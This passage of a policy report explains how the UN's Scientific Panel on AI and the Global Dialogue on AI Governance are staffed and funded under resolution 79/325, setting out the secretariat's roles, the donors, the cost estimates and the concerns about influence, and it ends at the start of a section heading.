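# Who runs and pays for the UN's Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance

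## What the General Assembly decided and who does the work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence ("the Panel") is a group of 40 experts who report once a year on what existing research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and cannot cover military AI. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Assembly appointed the 40 people the Secretary-General recommended. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according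 to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, as Co-Chairs. The Panel first met in person in Madrid that April. It does most of its work online. In its preliminary report, launched on 1 July, it counted over 60 virtual meetings in about three months (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

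The Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Dialogue") is a yearly UN meeting of at most two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the Panel. It alternates between Geneva and New York and always takes place alongside another UN event. The first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside a large annual AI summit, and drew over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. The second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Participants do not negotiate a text. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue.

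Both ideas came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General convened in October 2023 and whose 39 members also served in a personal capacity. Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* recounts that the body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It proposed a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue, and member states committed to both that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a wide agreement on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, which took almost another year. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* lists an elements paper in February 2025, a first draft in March and four revisions by mid-July. One point of dispute was what the Dialogue should lead to. In the third revision it was a General Assembly resolution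 on AI governance, and in the fourth a negotiated declaration, but the adopted version has only consultations on "common understandings". The Assembly then passed the resolution by consensus.

### Paragraph 10, phrase by phrase

Only paragraph 10 of the resolution deals with staff. In it, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to "facilitate, within existing resources and mandates, appropriate Secretariat support" for both new bodies, drawing on capacities from across the UN system. Nearly every phrase in this single-sentence paragraph leaves something unspecified.

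In the resolution, the General Assembly establishes the Panel and the Dialogue but no office to run them. The Secretary-General only has to "facilitate" support, which means making sure it exists, and the word "appropriate" lets him judge how much and what kind.

"Within existing resources" is UN budget wording that means the new task brings no new money from the regular budget, which member states fund through their dues. In the resolution's next paragraph, the Assembly encourages governments, companies and foundations to give voluntarily. The words "and mandates" mean that no office gains a new power, and whoever helps must do so under the tasks they already have.

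"System-wide capacities" covers more than the UN Secretariat, which is the central administration under the Secretary-General. It refers to the much larger UN system, including the specialized agencies, which have their own member states, budgets and governing bodies. The Secretary-General cannot simply order an agency to lend its staff, which may be one reason the verb is "facilitate".

The last body is the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN organisations coordinate their AI work. It is the only body the Assembly singles out in the paragraph as a source of support, and the Assembly introduces it with the word "including". The Secretary-General can therefore draw on people from the Working Group, among others, but the Assembly did not make it the secretariat.

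Paragraph 10 does not name the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which now coordinates the Panel's support staff, or any specialized agency. The resolution never mentions ODET or UNESCO, so accounts that say it gave ODET the job are mistaken. It mentions the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) once, in paragraph 6, and only because the ITU organises the Geneva summit alongside which the first Dialogue was to meet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, whose author negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says ODET was left out deliberately because member states were unwilling to place the secretariat there.

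### The Panel secretariat

On 4 February 2026, more than five months after the resolution, Secretary-General António Guterres announced that ODET, ITU and UNESCO would all supply members of the Panel's secretariat and that his Special Envoy, Amandeep Gill, would coordinate it. He was speaking at the press conference where he presented his 40 candidates (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The first reporter to speak read out paragraph 10 of the resolution and asked how a system without money would manage this. Guterres said he was sure that funding could be found.

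Those two sentences of the announcement describe most of the arrangement. Later that month, the Assembly decided the Panel's membership. According to the slightly fuller version in the UN's FAQ, Gill and ODET together coordinate the Panel secretariat, which has members from ITU and UNESCO "while also drawing on other system-wide capacities". That last phrase comes almost word for word from paragraph 10 and allows for staff from anywhere in the UN. The FAQ also limits the secretariat to an enabling role, with no say over the science.

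ODET is part of the UN Secretariat. UN ODET's *Key milestones* starts in 2018, when Guterres convened a panel on digital cooperation, and includes ODET's direct predecessor, the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the envoy's office into a standing one, and ODET began on 1 January 2025. It had existed for almost eight months when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, so the drafters could have named it. Gill heads ODET with the rank of Under-Secretary-General. Its total size is unclear, but the staff list in the Panel's preliminary report shows that it has at least eight people besides Gill.

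ITU and UNESCO are specialized agencies. ITU was founded in 1865 and has 194 member states. It coordinates global use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits, sets technical standards, and has held the AI for Good summit in Geneva since 2017. UNESCO works on education, science, culture and information. Its main credential in AI governance is its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all its member states adopted.

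The same staff list shows how the work was divided in the first half of 2026:

| Task | People | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | ODET (Gill) |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University, the UN's research arm |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), Department of Peace Operations (1) |

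That makes 21 people, of whom nine came from ODET, five from the two agencies that Guterres named, and seven from bodies he had not mentioned. The list doesn't show how many hours each person worked, and some of the rapporteurs may have given the Panel only a small part of their time. ODET staff held every post in coordination, fundraising and communications, while ITU and UNESCO contributed only rapporteurs, who normally record a group's discussions and write them up. Three other parts of the UN Secretariat, including the departments for conference management and for communications, also helped to prepare the report.

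Two of the seven rapporteurs came from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the UN's principal human rights body. OHCHR is part of the UN Secretariat, according to Digital Watch's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, so it is not a specialized agency and has no member states of its own. No public document gives it a formal role in the Panel secretariat. The Assembly did not mention it in paragraph 10, nor did Guterres in February, and it does not appear in the FAQ's description of the secretariat. Its two rapporteurs fit under "other system-wide capacities", as do their colleagues from the industrial development organisation and Peace Operations.

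### The Dialogue's joint secretariat

The Dialogue's secretariat is organized differently from the Panel's, although the same paragraph 10 covers both bodies. ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General form a joint secretariat that supports the Dialogue's Co-Chairs. ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for the Geneva session, according to the UN's FAQ on the Dialogue and ITU's opening-day press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In the Panel's secretariat, ODET coordinates and the agencies send people.

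The published accounts also differ on smaller points. ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*, published before the session, omits the Executive Office, although the United Nations (2026) included it in a notice of 15 June. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, published after the session, says that ITU coordinated the preparations and does not mention UNESCO. But in her opening speech, quoted in ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin credited UNESCO alongside ITU and added that ITU was mobilising expertise through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The evidence better supports joint coordination by ITU and UNESCO.

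The preparations took eight months. They included thematic and regional consultations, 1,532 written submissions, and a worldwide call for participants from developing countries who needed help with travel costs. The programme had four thematic clusters, each with a government and a non-government co-chair and supported by UN bodies. Peggy Hicks, a director at OHCHR, opened the human rights session. The United Nations transcript *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* records her describing her office and the World Bank as the "UN system co-leads" who had conceived and supported the session. The World Bank's representative thanked OHCHR for doing much of the work. OHCHR's role covered one of the four clusters and did not make it a member of the joint secretariat.

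It is not yet clear who will coordinate the New York session. In its press release, ITU tied its own role and UNESCO's to "the first session", and as of November 2026 the FAQ listed no coordinator for the second. More is settled on the political side, where the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea respectively, as Co-Chairs for 2027 on 16 October.

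### How long the arrangement may last

The new Co-Chairs are the only change in leadership that the UN has announced since July. UN ODET still listed Gill as its head in October, and the Dialogue's joint secretariat had the same four members a month later. More changes may follow, because so much of this arrangement depends on decisions by Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. He set up the Panel secretariat by announcement, and his successor could rearrange it in the same way, as long as the result still fits paragraph 10. ODET itself is more secure because the General Assembly created it. The Assembly's backing does not extend to ODET's coordinating role or to the choice of Gill, whom Guterres introduced in February as "my Special Envoy".

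Nobody yet knows who will succeed Guterres. The Security Council, which must recommend a candidate, held its tenth straw poll on 30 November without a result, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report from 4 December. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with eleven votes to four, but two of the four came from permanent members, any one of which can block a candidate. The UN has not explained what happens if the post is empty on 1 January. Some diplomats think one of the current under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the selection critical and say Guterres is leaving at a critical moment for AI governance worldwide. The Panel secretariat's more modest, practical worry is timing,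 because the next annual report is due at the New York session in May and a caretaker or newcomer would have about four months to confirm or change the team behind it.

Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may also consider and decide whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue continue. It may do this during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Both bodies continue if the Assembly does nothing, though neither is guaranteed to survive the review unchanged. Member states could also use the review to name an office in the text, which they did not do in 2025. Paragraph 8 charges Williams and Cha, as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, with holding consultations among governments that feed into the review. The 40 experts hold appointments until February 2029, well over a year after the session opens.

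## Should one central office or several agencies run the secretariat?

Nearly every proposal for the secretariat combines a central office with staff from the agencies. The dispute is over who leads, and it began before the Panel existed.

### The case for a central office

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General. The office would support the scientific panel, the policy dialogue and other bodies the report proposed, such as an AI standards exchange and a training network. The advisory body called the office the "glue" between these projects.

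The advisers argued that one office could serve everything with "lower overheads and transaction costs than if each were supported by different organizations", though they put no figure on the saving. They also noted that many UN bodies deal with AI, but each works within its own mandate and none covers the whole subject. An office under the Secretary-General would have connections across the UN system "without being tied to one part of it", which they thought important because nobody knows which fields AI will change most. The UN Secretariat also already has working arrangements for funding and administration, and the advisers had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation.

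The advisers did not want the AI office to work alone. The Panel's support team would come from the office and from agencies such as ITU and UNESCO, and the office could borrow staff from OHCHR, the United Nations University and others. A steering committee, which the office would lead jointly with ITU, UNESCO and the UN's trade and development body, would review progress every three months. The advisers were not entirely disinterested, however, since Guterres had convened them and ODET's predecessor ran an expert survey for their report.

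The General Assembly never created an office devoted to AI. ODET, which has a wider digital remit, comes closest, and by February 2025 some outside groups were proposing it by name. ECNL and Global Partners Digital, which work on civil society and human rights, wrote in their *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* that ODET "should serve as the secretariat". They also wanted an advisory council with representatives of OHCHR, two other intergovernmental agencies, academia and civil society. The council would serve for two years and work with ODET on the yearly work plan that the Panel would receive. A similar council would help ODET set the Dialogue's agenda.

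This arrangement has outsiders monitor a central office, which partly addresses the worry about concentrating the work in one place. But it also gives ODET and the council influence over what the scientists study. The two groups did not explain why they preferred ODET to an agency, and their later letters suggest that they cared more about involving OHCHR.

Developing countries were also open to a central office at first. On 19 February 2025 the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together with China, said that "a dedicated office could coordinate efforts". On 14 March it said it was still discussing how to word the secretariat clause, but it already agreed that the UN Secretariat would support the Panel "in coordination with relevant agencies". The group did not mention ODET in either statement.

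The debate has continued since the negotiations ended. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), published in August, argues that ODET should lead work on linking the Dialogue with the many other forums on AI governance because it is "best placed to coordinate across the UN system" and to balance governments, companies, academia and civil society. ITU and UNESCO had coordinated the Dialogue's first session a month earlier.

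### The case for sharing the work

In his Council on Foreign Relations article on the Panel, former Group of 77 negotiator Tony Oweke argues that several UN bodies, whose mandates on AI and digital governance often clash, are competing for shrinking donor funding. He says they fight over mandates and lobby governments to take negotiating positions that strengthen one body at another's expense. He adds that some give advice based on "self-serving interpretations of rules and procedure".

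According to Oweke, governments therefore wanted to protect the Panel from the UN. They wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, and the experts to decide the content of the reports and the working procedures. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET, and looked instead to the wider expertise of the bodies in the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI.

The first part of this argument is a good reason to limit whoever runs the secretariat. It is a weaker reason to prefer agencies to ODET, because the agencies compete for the same money. Sharing the work stops any single body from controlling the Panel, but it also brings the rivals into the secretariat. There is also a tension in Oweke's account. If the UN's role is only to book rooms and keep the calendar, the secretariat hardly needs broad expertise in AI. It needs that expertise only if its staff help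 with the substance, which governments supposedly wanted to prevent.

Other accounts support what Oweke says about rivalry. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, cited diplomats at the UN who described a "turf war" between Gill and agencies such as ITU and UNESCO, which argued that they already did what Gill was proposing. The Internet Governance Project (2025), an internet policy research group, described UN organs that "vie for influence, resources, and relevance" as ODET took shape. The narrower claim, that states refused to give ODET the secretariat, seems to come only from Oweke. No public statement from another delegation, from ITU, UNESCO or ODET, or from Costa Rica and Spain appears to confirm or deny it.

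A more positive argument for the agencies is that they know their subjects. Lynch quoted a confidential US paper from 2024 that argued for strengthening existing UN bodies over creating new ones for AI. The UN's food agency, for example, could look at AI and food security, and its weather agency at forecasting. In the same article, Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, worried about an attempt to concentrate governance functions in the Secretary-General's office. In the UN system's white paper on AI governance, members of the Inter-Agency Working Group identified existing UN instruments that range from general principles to rules for single sectors.

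The most detailed plan for using that knowledge came from Oxford. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) divided the work by task. ODET would set the criteria for experts, process the applications and propose a list of candidates. Each of four working groups would have a vice-chair from an organisation with relevant experience. The proposal suggested ITU for AI and sustainable development, UNESCO for the effects of AI on society, and the UN Development Programme for access to AI. For capabilities and risks, it suggested the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had helped to produce the first International AI Safety Report.

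Their main reason was institutional memory. The experts would serve two-year terms, and some would leave early because of the workload, so each group needed an organisation that could learn from one report to the next. The proposal comes close to a third option, since it brings a national institute into the Panel's work. But like the other proposals discussed here, it keeps the secretariat within the UN.

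### How the clause changed

The co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain, rewrote the secretariat clause several times between February and August 2025. These drafts are the best evidence of what states wanted because they were written during the negotiations.

| Date in 2025 | Version | What it provides for | Bodies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Elements paper | "a secretariat located within the UN, in coordination with UN agencies" | None |
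| 19 March | Zero draft, paragraph 21 | The Secretary-General is to "operationalize a Secretariat" | ODET, ITU, UNESCO |
| 4 June | Revision 2, paragraph 9 | He is to "facilitate, within existing resources and mandate, appropriate Secretariat support" | None |
| 24 June | Revision 3, paragraph 10 | Same | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |
| 17 July | Revision 4, paragraph 10 | Same | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |
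| 26 August | Resolution 79/325, paragraph 10 | Same, but "mandates" in the plural | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |

The UN's starting point, the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), ruled out a host outside the UN and left everything else open. Three weeks later, the co-facilitators' zero draft named ODET, ITU and UNESCO, with none of them in the lead. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reprinted that draft and commented on ten of its 23 paragraphs, but not on the one naming these three bodies.

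Human rights groups did object. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three individuals said they were "deeply concerned" that the clause was limited to those three bodies and gave OHCHR no clearly defined role. ECNL and Global Partners Digital signed, two months after proposing ODET as the secretariat. Their earlier plan had given OHCHR a seat on the council, so they had not necessarily changed their minds. None of the versions in the table mentions OHCHR.

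The text changed significantly in the second revision, which the co-facilitators sent to the UN General Assembly's members on 4 June. This revision removed all three names and replaced the instruction to set up a secretariat with a request to arrange "appropriate" support. It also added the words "within existing resources".

Revision 1, of 15 May, probably still had the names, because CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists their removal among the changes made in Revision 2. If so, the names were still there after delegations had gone through the zero draft together in five readings. They were then removed after three readings of Revision 1 in late May, judging by the dates in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* timeline. In a letter of 4 June, published by the UN (2025), the co-facilitators said they had based the new draft on member states' edits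 and on "bridging proposals" where delegations disagreed. This does not show who asked for the names to be removed, or why.

Oweke's explanation fits, but so do others. An objection to ODET alone would not have required the co-facilitators to drop ITU and UNESCO as well. Delegations may have failed to agree on which bodies to name, and so named none. They may also have been concerned about cost, since an office told to set up a secretariat can more easily ask for a budget. Or the co-facilitators may have removed the names as part of a general trimming of the text. CADE describes Revision 2 as less detailed than earlier versions, and the revision also dropped a proposed appointment committee and a new plenary body on AI.

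Revision 3 better supports Oweke's account. In that draft for the UN General Assembly, the co-facilitators added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to the bodies named, which matches his statement that states wanted to draw on the group's members. The addition also gave the agencies a way to be involved again. Revision 4 and the text that the General Assembly adopted named the same bodies.

The secretariat was probably not a leading concern for most developing countries by then. At the adoption, the Group of 77 listed its priorities as capacity-building, a role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and the continuity of both bodies, and did not mention the secretariat. The issue may have been settled weeks earlier, or it may always have mattered less to the bloc than to the people negotiating the paragraph.

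When Guterres announced the Panel secretariat in February 2026, he named ODET, ITU and UNESCO, the same three bodies that had been dropped from the text in June 2025. He also put his own envoy in charge of coordinating them, which went further than the zero draft.

### Neutrality, expertise and what states intended

Supporters of a central office see its independence from any one sector as an advantage. ITU runs a large AI summit and UNESCO promotes its own ethics recommendation, so either could gain if the Panel's reports drew attention to its work. But ODET, which oversees the Global Digital Compact, has interests too, and Lynch's diplomatic sources described Gill as a participant in the turf war. An office that reports to the Secretary-General can still want a larger role for itself, even if it isn't tied to a single field. The advisory body's steering committee and the council that ECNL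 and Global Partners Digital proposed were both ways to keep that in check, but Guterres announced neither.

The best evidence on the secretariat's neutrality would be the Panel's drafts with the staff's comments on them. Readers could also check whether the coordinating office's programmes got more favourable treatment than similar ones elsewhere, though they would need several annual reports to see a pattern.

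The Group of 77 (2026) thanked a joint secretariat "led by UNESCO and ITU" for its work at the first Dialogue, so two agencies can evidently share the lead well enough to hold a large conference. But a conference is a poor guide to a scientific report, which needs someone to settle disagreements over drafting and take the blame for delays.

If the Panel's borrowed rapporteurs help the experts find and summarise research in their fields, the breadth of expertise they add is worth some confusion. If they mostly take notes, a single office could do the job with fewer people. Job descriptions, hours worked and the experts' own accounts would go most of the way to showing which is true. A published statement of who decides when ODET and an agency disagree would show whether responsibility is unclear or only shared.

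ODET's coordinating role fits the wording of resolution 79/325, which left the choice to the Secretary-General. It also resembles what the Group of 77 said it could accept in March 2025. It fits less well with the negotiations that followed, in which states removed ODET's name from the text. If Oweke is right about their reasons, Guterres gave the office a role that states had deliberately withheld.

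The written edits that delegations submitted between 15 May and 4 June 2025 would show who wanted ODET removed and why. An account from a second negotiator would also help, ideally from a developed country, since Oweke spoke for the other side. Without either, the next real test is the review of the Global Digital Compact. If states keep the paragraph unchanged then, that would be only weak evidence of consent, because governments often avoid reopening a text that took months to agree.

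## Who pays, and what the money could influence

Whichever office runs the secretariat has to find money for it, because governments asked for the work to be done "within existing resources". In paragraph 11 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly invited voluntary contributions from governments and private donors. The only specific use it named for them was travel support for participants from developing countries.

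These contributions must be "made public in the interest of full transparency". Negotiators added that condition late, between the drafts of 4 June 2025 (United Nations, 2025) and 24 June 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The Assembly didn't specify what donors or the UN must publish, so a list of names alone might be enough to comply. It also set no limits on who can give, so an AI developer could donate to the panel that assesses its products, as long as the gift was public.

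### What the UN expected to pay

Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution, a UN Secretariat official read out a cost estimate of $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

These figures are low because they leave out most of the likely costs, including travel and daily allowances for Panel members, experts and people attending the Dialogue, which the official assumed donors would cover under paragraph 11. They also leave out other meeting costs, which the official said nobody could estimate until the meetings' timing, location and format were known. The official added that the UN's ability to do the work would depend on having enough cash, "including through voluntary contributions". Governments therefore knew before adopting the resolution that the plan relied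 on donors. The United Kingdom said it regretted the lack of clarity about costs and wanted to see them contained.

The estimate also shows that the Panel and Dialogue may need new money. The phrase "within existing resources" applies to the support staff in paragraph 10, while the estimate covered activities under other paragraphs, such as the Panel's work and the Dialogue's meetings. The UN Secretariat said it would absorb the 2025 cost but might ask the Assembly's budget committee for extra money for 2026. Any needs for 2027 would go into that year's budget proposal.

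ODET had little money to spare. Its predecessor relied on voluntary contributions until the end of 2024, even for Gill's post, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The committee examines spending requests before governments decide on them. Guterres had asked for $2.69 million for ODET in 2025 and $3.44 million in 2026, to move six existing posts onto the regular budget and create ten new ones. The committee supported moving the six posts but opposed creating any new ones, partly because it wanted a clearer account of what ODET would coordinate. Governments followed its advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

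Guterres's first UN budget proposal for 2026 included additional resources for ODET. His revised proposal cut overall resources by 15.1% and posts by 18.8% compared with 2025. The Assembly approved $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The $3.44 million for ODET was requested before these cuts, so the office may have received a quite different amount.

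If ODET still had only six regular posts in mid-2026, at least three of the nine people it assigned to the Panel were paid from other sources. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* says ODET has "only a handful of posts" and depends heavily on voluntary funding. Two of the nine worked on fundraising and logistics for the Panel. ODET may therefore be asking some of the same donors to support both the Panel and itself.

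### The cash shortage

An approved budget only gives the UN permission to spend. The cash comes from member states' dues, which many pay late or not in full. On 4 February 2026, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of the South African Broadcasting Corporation asked Guterres about money and said people were talking about the UN running out of it in July, the month of the first Dialogue.

Guterres expected donors to come forward because the Panel served a global interest, but he named no donor and no amount. On the UN's finances as a whole, he said he was sure that member states would pay their dues and confident that they would change the financial rules so that the organisation could keep operating. When another reporter asked why he thought the United States would pay, Guterres replied that paying dues was an obligation, not a matter of confidence.

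Despite the shortage, the Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July and the Dialogue met five days later. The Panel secretariat gave donors much of the credit for the report.

### The four donors

On the last page of the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Panel secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions". It says the Panel could not have done its work without them. In-kind contributions can include meeting rooms or staff. The page does not give amounts or show which donors gave money and which gave services. It also covers only the Panel, so it does not show who paid for the Dialogue.

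In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) name the same four donors and call on the UN to publish the amounts donated and any conditions attached. They stress that the missing details are "not evidence of capture", but argue that readers cannot judge a donor's influence from its name alone.

The objection is fair, and the UN could easily answer part of it. In 2024 the budget advisers asked for a list of donations to ODET's predecessor, and the UN Secretariat gave them one with amounts:

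| Donor, January 2021 to November 2024 | US dollars |
|---|---|
| European Union | 1,794,475 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 1,500,000 |
| Digital cooperation fund, run by a UN trust fund office | 583,938 |
| Japan | 321,197 |
| UNICEF | 274,268 |
| Switzerland | 200,000 |
| United Kingdom | 194,693 |
| Gates Foundation | 93,458 |
| International Organisation of La Francophonie, a body of French-speaking countries | 39,752 |

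The official total was $5,271,782, an unexplained $270,000 or so more than the sum of these lines. The list is still far more informative than the Panel's. It shows that two donors gave well over half the money. But it doesn't include any conditions on the donations, so copying it would meet only some of what Tucker and colleagues ask for.

The Panel's only private donor is the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group founded by eBay's creator, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to a *Guardian* disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative US outlet. The disclosure didn't give the size of the investment. The shareholding means that a donor to the Panel has had a financial interest in a company whose technology the Panel assesses.

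This is a good reason to publish the terms of the gift, but there is no sign that the gift affected the report. Tucker and colleagues criticise the report for giving too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, but they link that emphasis to the research interests of some prominent members, not to the donors. Such connections are hard to avoid, and their own article has them too. The website that published it has received money from the Omidyar Network, and Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

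Industry money also reaches some Panel members through their salaries. Four of the 40 work mainly for large US technology companies, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The resolution requires members to disclose, throughout their term, any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, but paragraph 11 does not require foundations or companies that donate to disclose their investments.

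### What the Madrid meeting bought

The Panel's three-day meeting in Madrid in April 2026 is the clearest example of what outside money may pay for. The members came from 33 countries, mostly did not know each other, and had less than three months left to write their report.

Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio described the results to governments on 19 June, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), another automatic transcript. In Madrid the members discussed the report's structure and scope. They also formed a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven working groups, which met every week to make urgent decisions about the text. Because they were concerned that one member's strong objection to a finding could hold up the whole report, they decided that each member would read the finished text and either approve it or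 have their disagreement recorded at the end. No member could veto the report, and none recorded a disagreement.

Bengio called the meeting an "unequivocal success", said more of them would be "vital", and asked governments to keep funding them. That request meant he wasn't a neutral judge, but the meeting did produce the editorial group and the sign-off procedure. Members might have managed both by video call, though probably more slowly.

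Bengio did not say in his speech who had paid. Spain is the obvious candidate because it is both the host country and a donor, but the donor page does not link any gift to a particular expense, so Spain may have provided the venue, the flights, both or neither.

The UN's plans for other expert groups give a rough idea of the travel cost. In the same 2024 request that covered ODET, the UN Secretariat budgeted $133,100 to bring 15 experts to two sessions and $156,900 to bring 48 working group members to one session, or about $4,400 and $3,300 per trip. At those rates, bringing all 40 Panel members to Madrid would have cost between $130,000 and $180,000, excluding rooms and staff. Travel to this one meeting could have cost more than the UN's highest yearly estimate for the resolution, which did not include travel because that was left to donors.

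Paying for a meeting like this gives a donor a say in whether the members meet at all, and perhaps when and where, though it does not let the donor write the report. A government that disliked the first report could decline to pay for the next meeting without commenting on a draft. Members who knew this might become more cautious, even if no donor threatened anything. Bengio made his request to governments with a direct interest in the report's findings, less than two weeks before it came out. There is no evidence that this influenced the text, which members had largely negotiated by then. The risk is greater for the first full annual report, due in 2027, if the Panel has to raise money while its members are still writing.

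### Donations, a shared pool or the regular budget

The best argument for voluntary money is that it arrived in time. The General Assembly settled the 2026 budget at the end of December 2025, weeks before it appointed the Panel, and the members met in Madrid about two months after their appointment. A request for money from the regular budget could have taken much longer, and the budget advisers had already turned down ten posts for ODET at a time when the UN had more money.

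Four donors are few for a panel whose members serve until February 2029, and the acknowledgements in the preliminary report do not show whether any of them has promised money for work after that report. Global Solutions Initiative accepts that ODET needs outside money, but wants clear and consistent criteria for vetting it. Vetting could exclude a donor with an obvious conflict of interest, but the Panel could still lose funding if a suitable donor later stopped paying.

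Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, or a fund reserved for the Panel, instead of earmarking national donations for particular purposes. No government could then say it had paid for a given meeting or chapter. They address the proposal to member states and the UN Secretariat because the Panel cannot arrange this alone. They also call for separating the Panel's scientific work from ODET, and are uneasy that a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

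Pooling would not be new to ODET, whose predecessor received more than a tenth of its donations through the digital cooperation fund. But pooling can hide who gave the money. The table above lists the fund as a single donor and does not name the people or governments who paid into it. A pool for the Panel would have to publish its contributors and their amounts, or it would undermine the transparency that paragraph 11 requires. It would also do little to reduce dependence if one or two governments supplied most of the money. Pledges covering the members' whole three-year term would do more to reduce it.

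Public arguments for paying for the Panel from the regular budget are hard to find. Tucker and colleagues do not discuss it. The closest is a December 2024 debate on the wider package that included ODET, reported in the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. The United Kingdom said it was disappointed by cuts the budget advisers had recommended, and the United States urged the committee not to postpone the decision. By August 2025, the United Kingdom wanted to contain the Panel's costs, and the United States, under a new administration, was warning global bodies against undue influence over AI governance.

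There is still a reasonable case for funding the Panel from dues. All member states owe them, so the Panel would no longer depend on a few rich donors, and developing countries would help to pay for it too. But governments could still cut the money in the budget committee, and dues can arrive late, as Guterres made clear in his answers in February. The United States owes the largest share, so the Panel would remain exposed to one government's decisions.

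Even at the higher estimate, travel to one meeting a year for all 40 members would take about one dollar in every 19,000 of the UN's 2026 budget. The larger obstacle would be getting governments to agree that a panel they created "within existing resources" should have its own line in a budget they are cutting.

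## Can the secretariat support the Panel without steering it?

Donors can affect whether the Panel meets, but the staff who organise its work are much closer to the text of its reports. Under the United Nations FAQ, the staff have only an "enabling" role, with no say over the science, and the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. In its preliminary report, the Panel takes responsibility for the content and states that it "exercised full discretion" over what to include. Its members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

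These limits rule out orders but still allow a lot of help. In the same FAQ, the UN also offers the Panel "substantive support" on request, which normally means work on the content. That goes beyond the administrative and logistical help that Oweke says governments had in mind. The FAQ doesn't specify who can make a request. If a Co-Chair or a single working group can, staff could write the first draft of a chapter without most of the 40 members having asked for it.

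### Influence without orders

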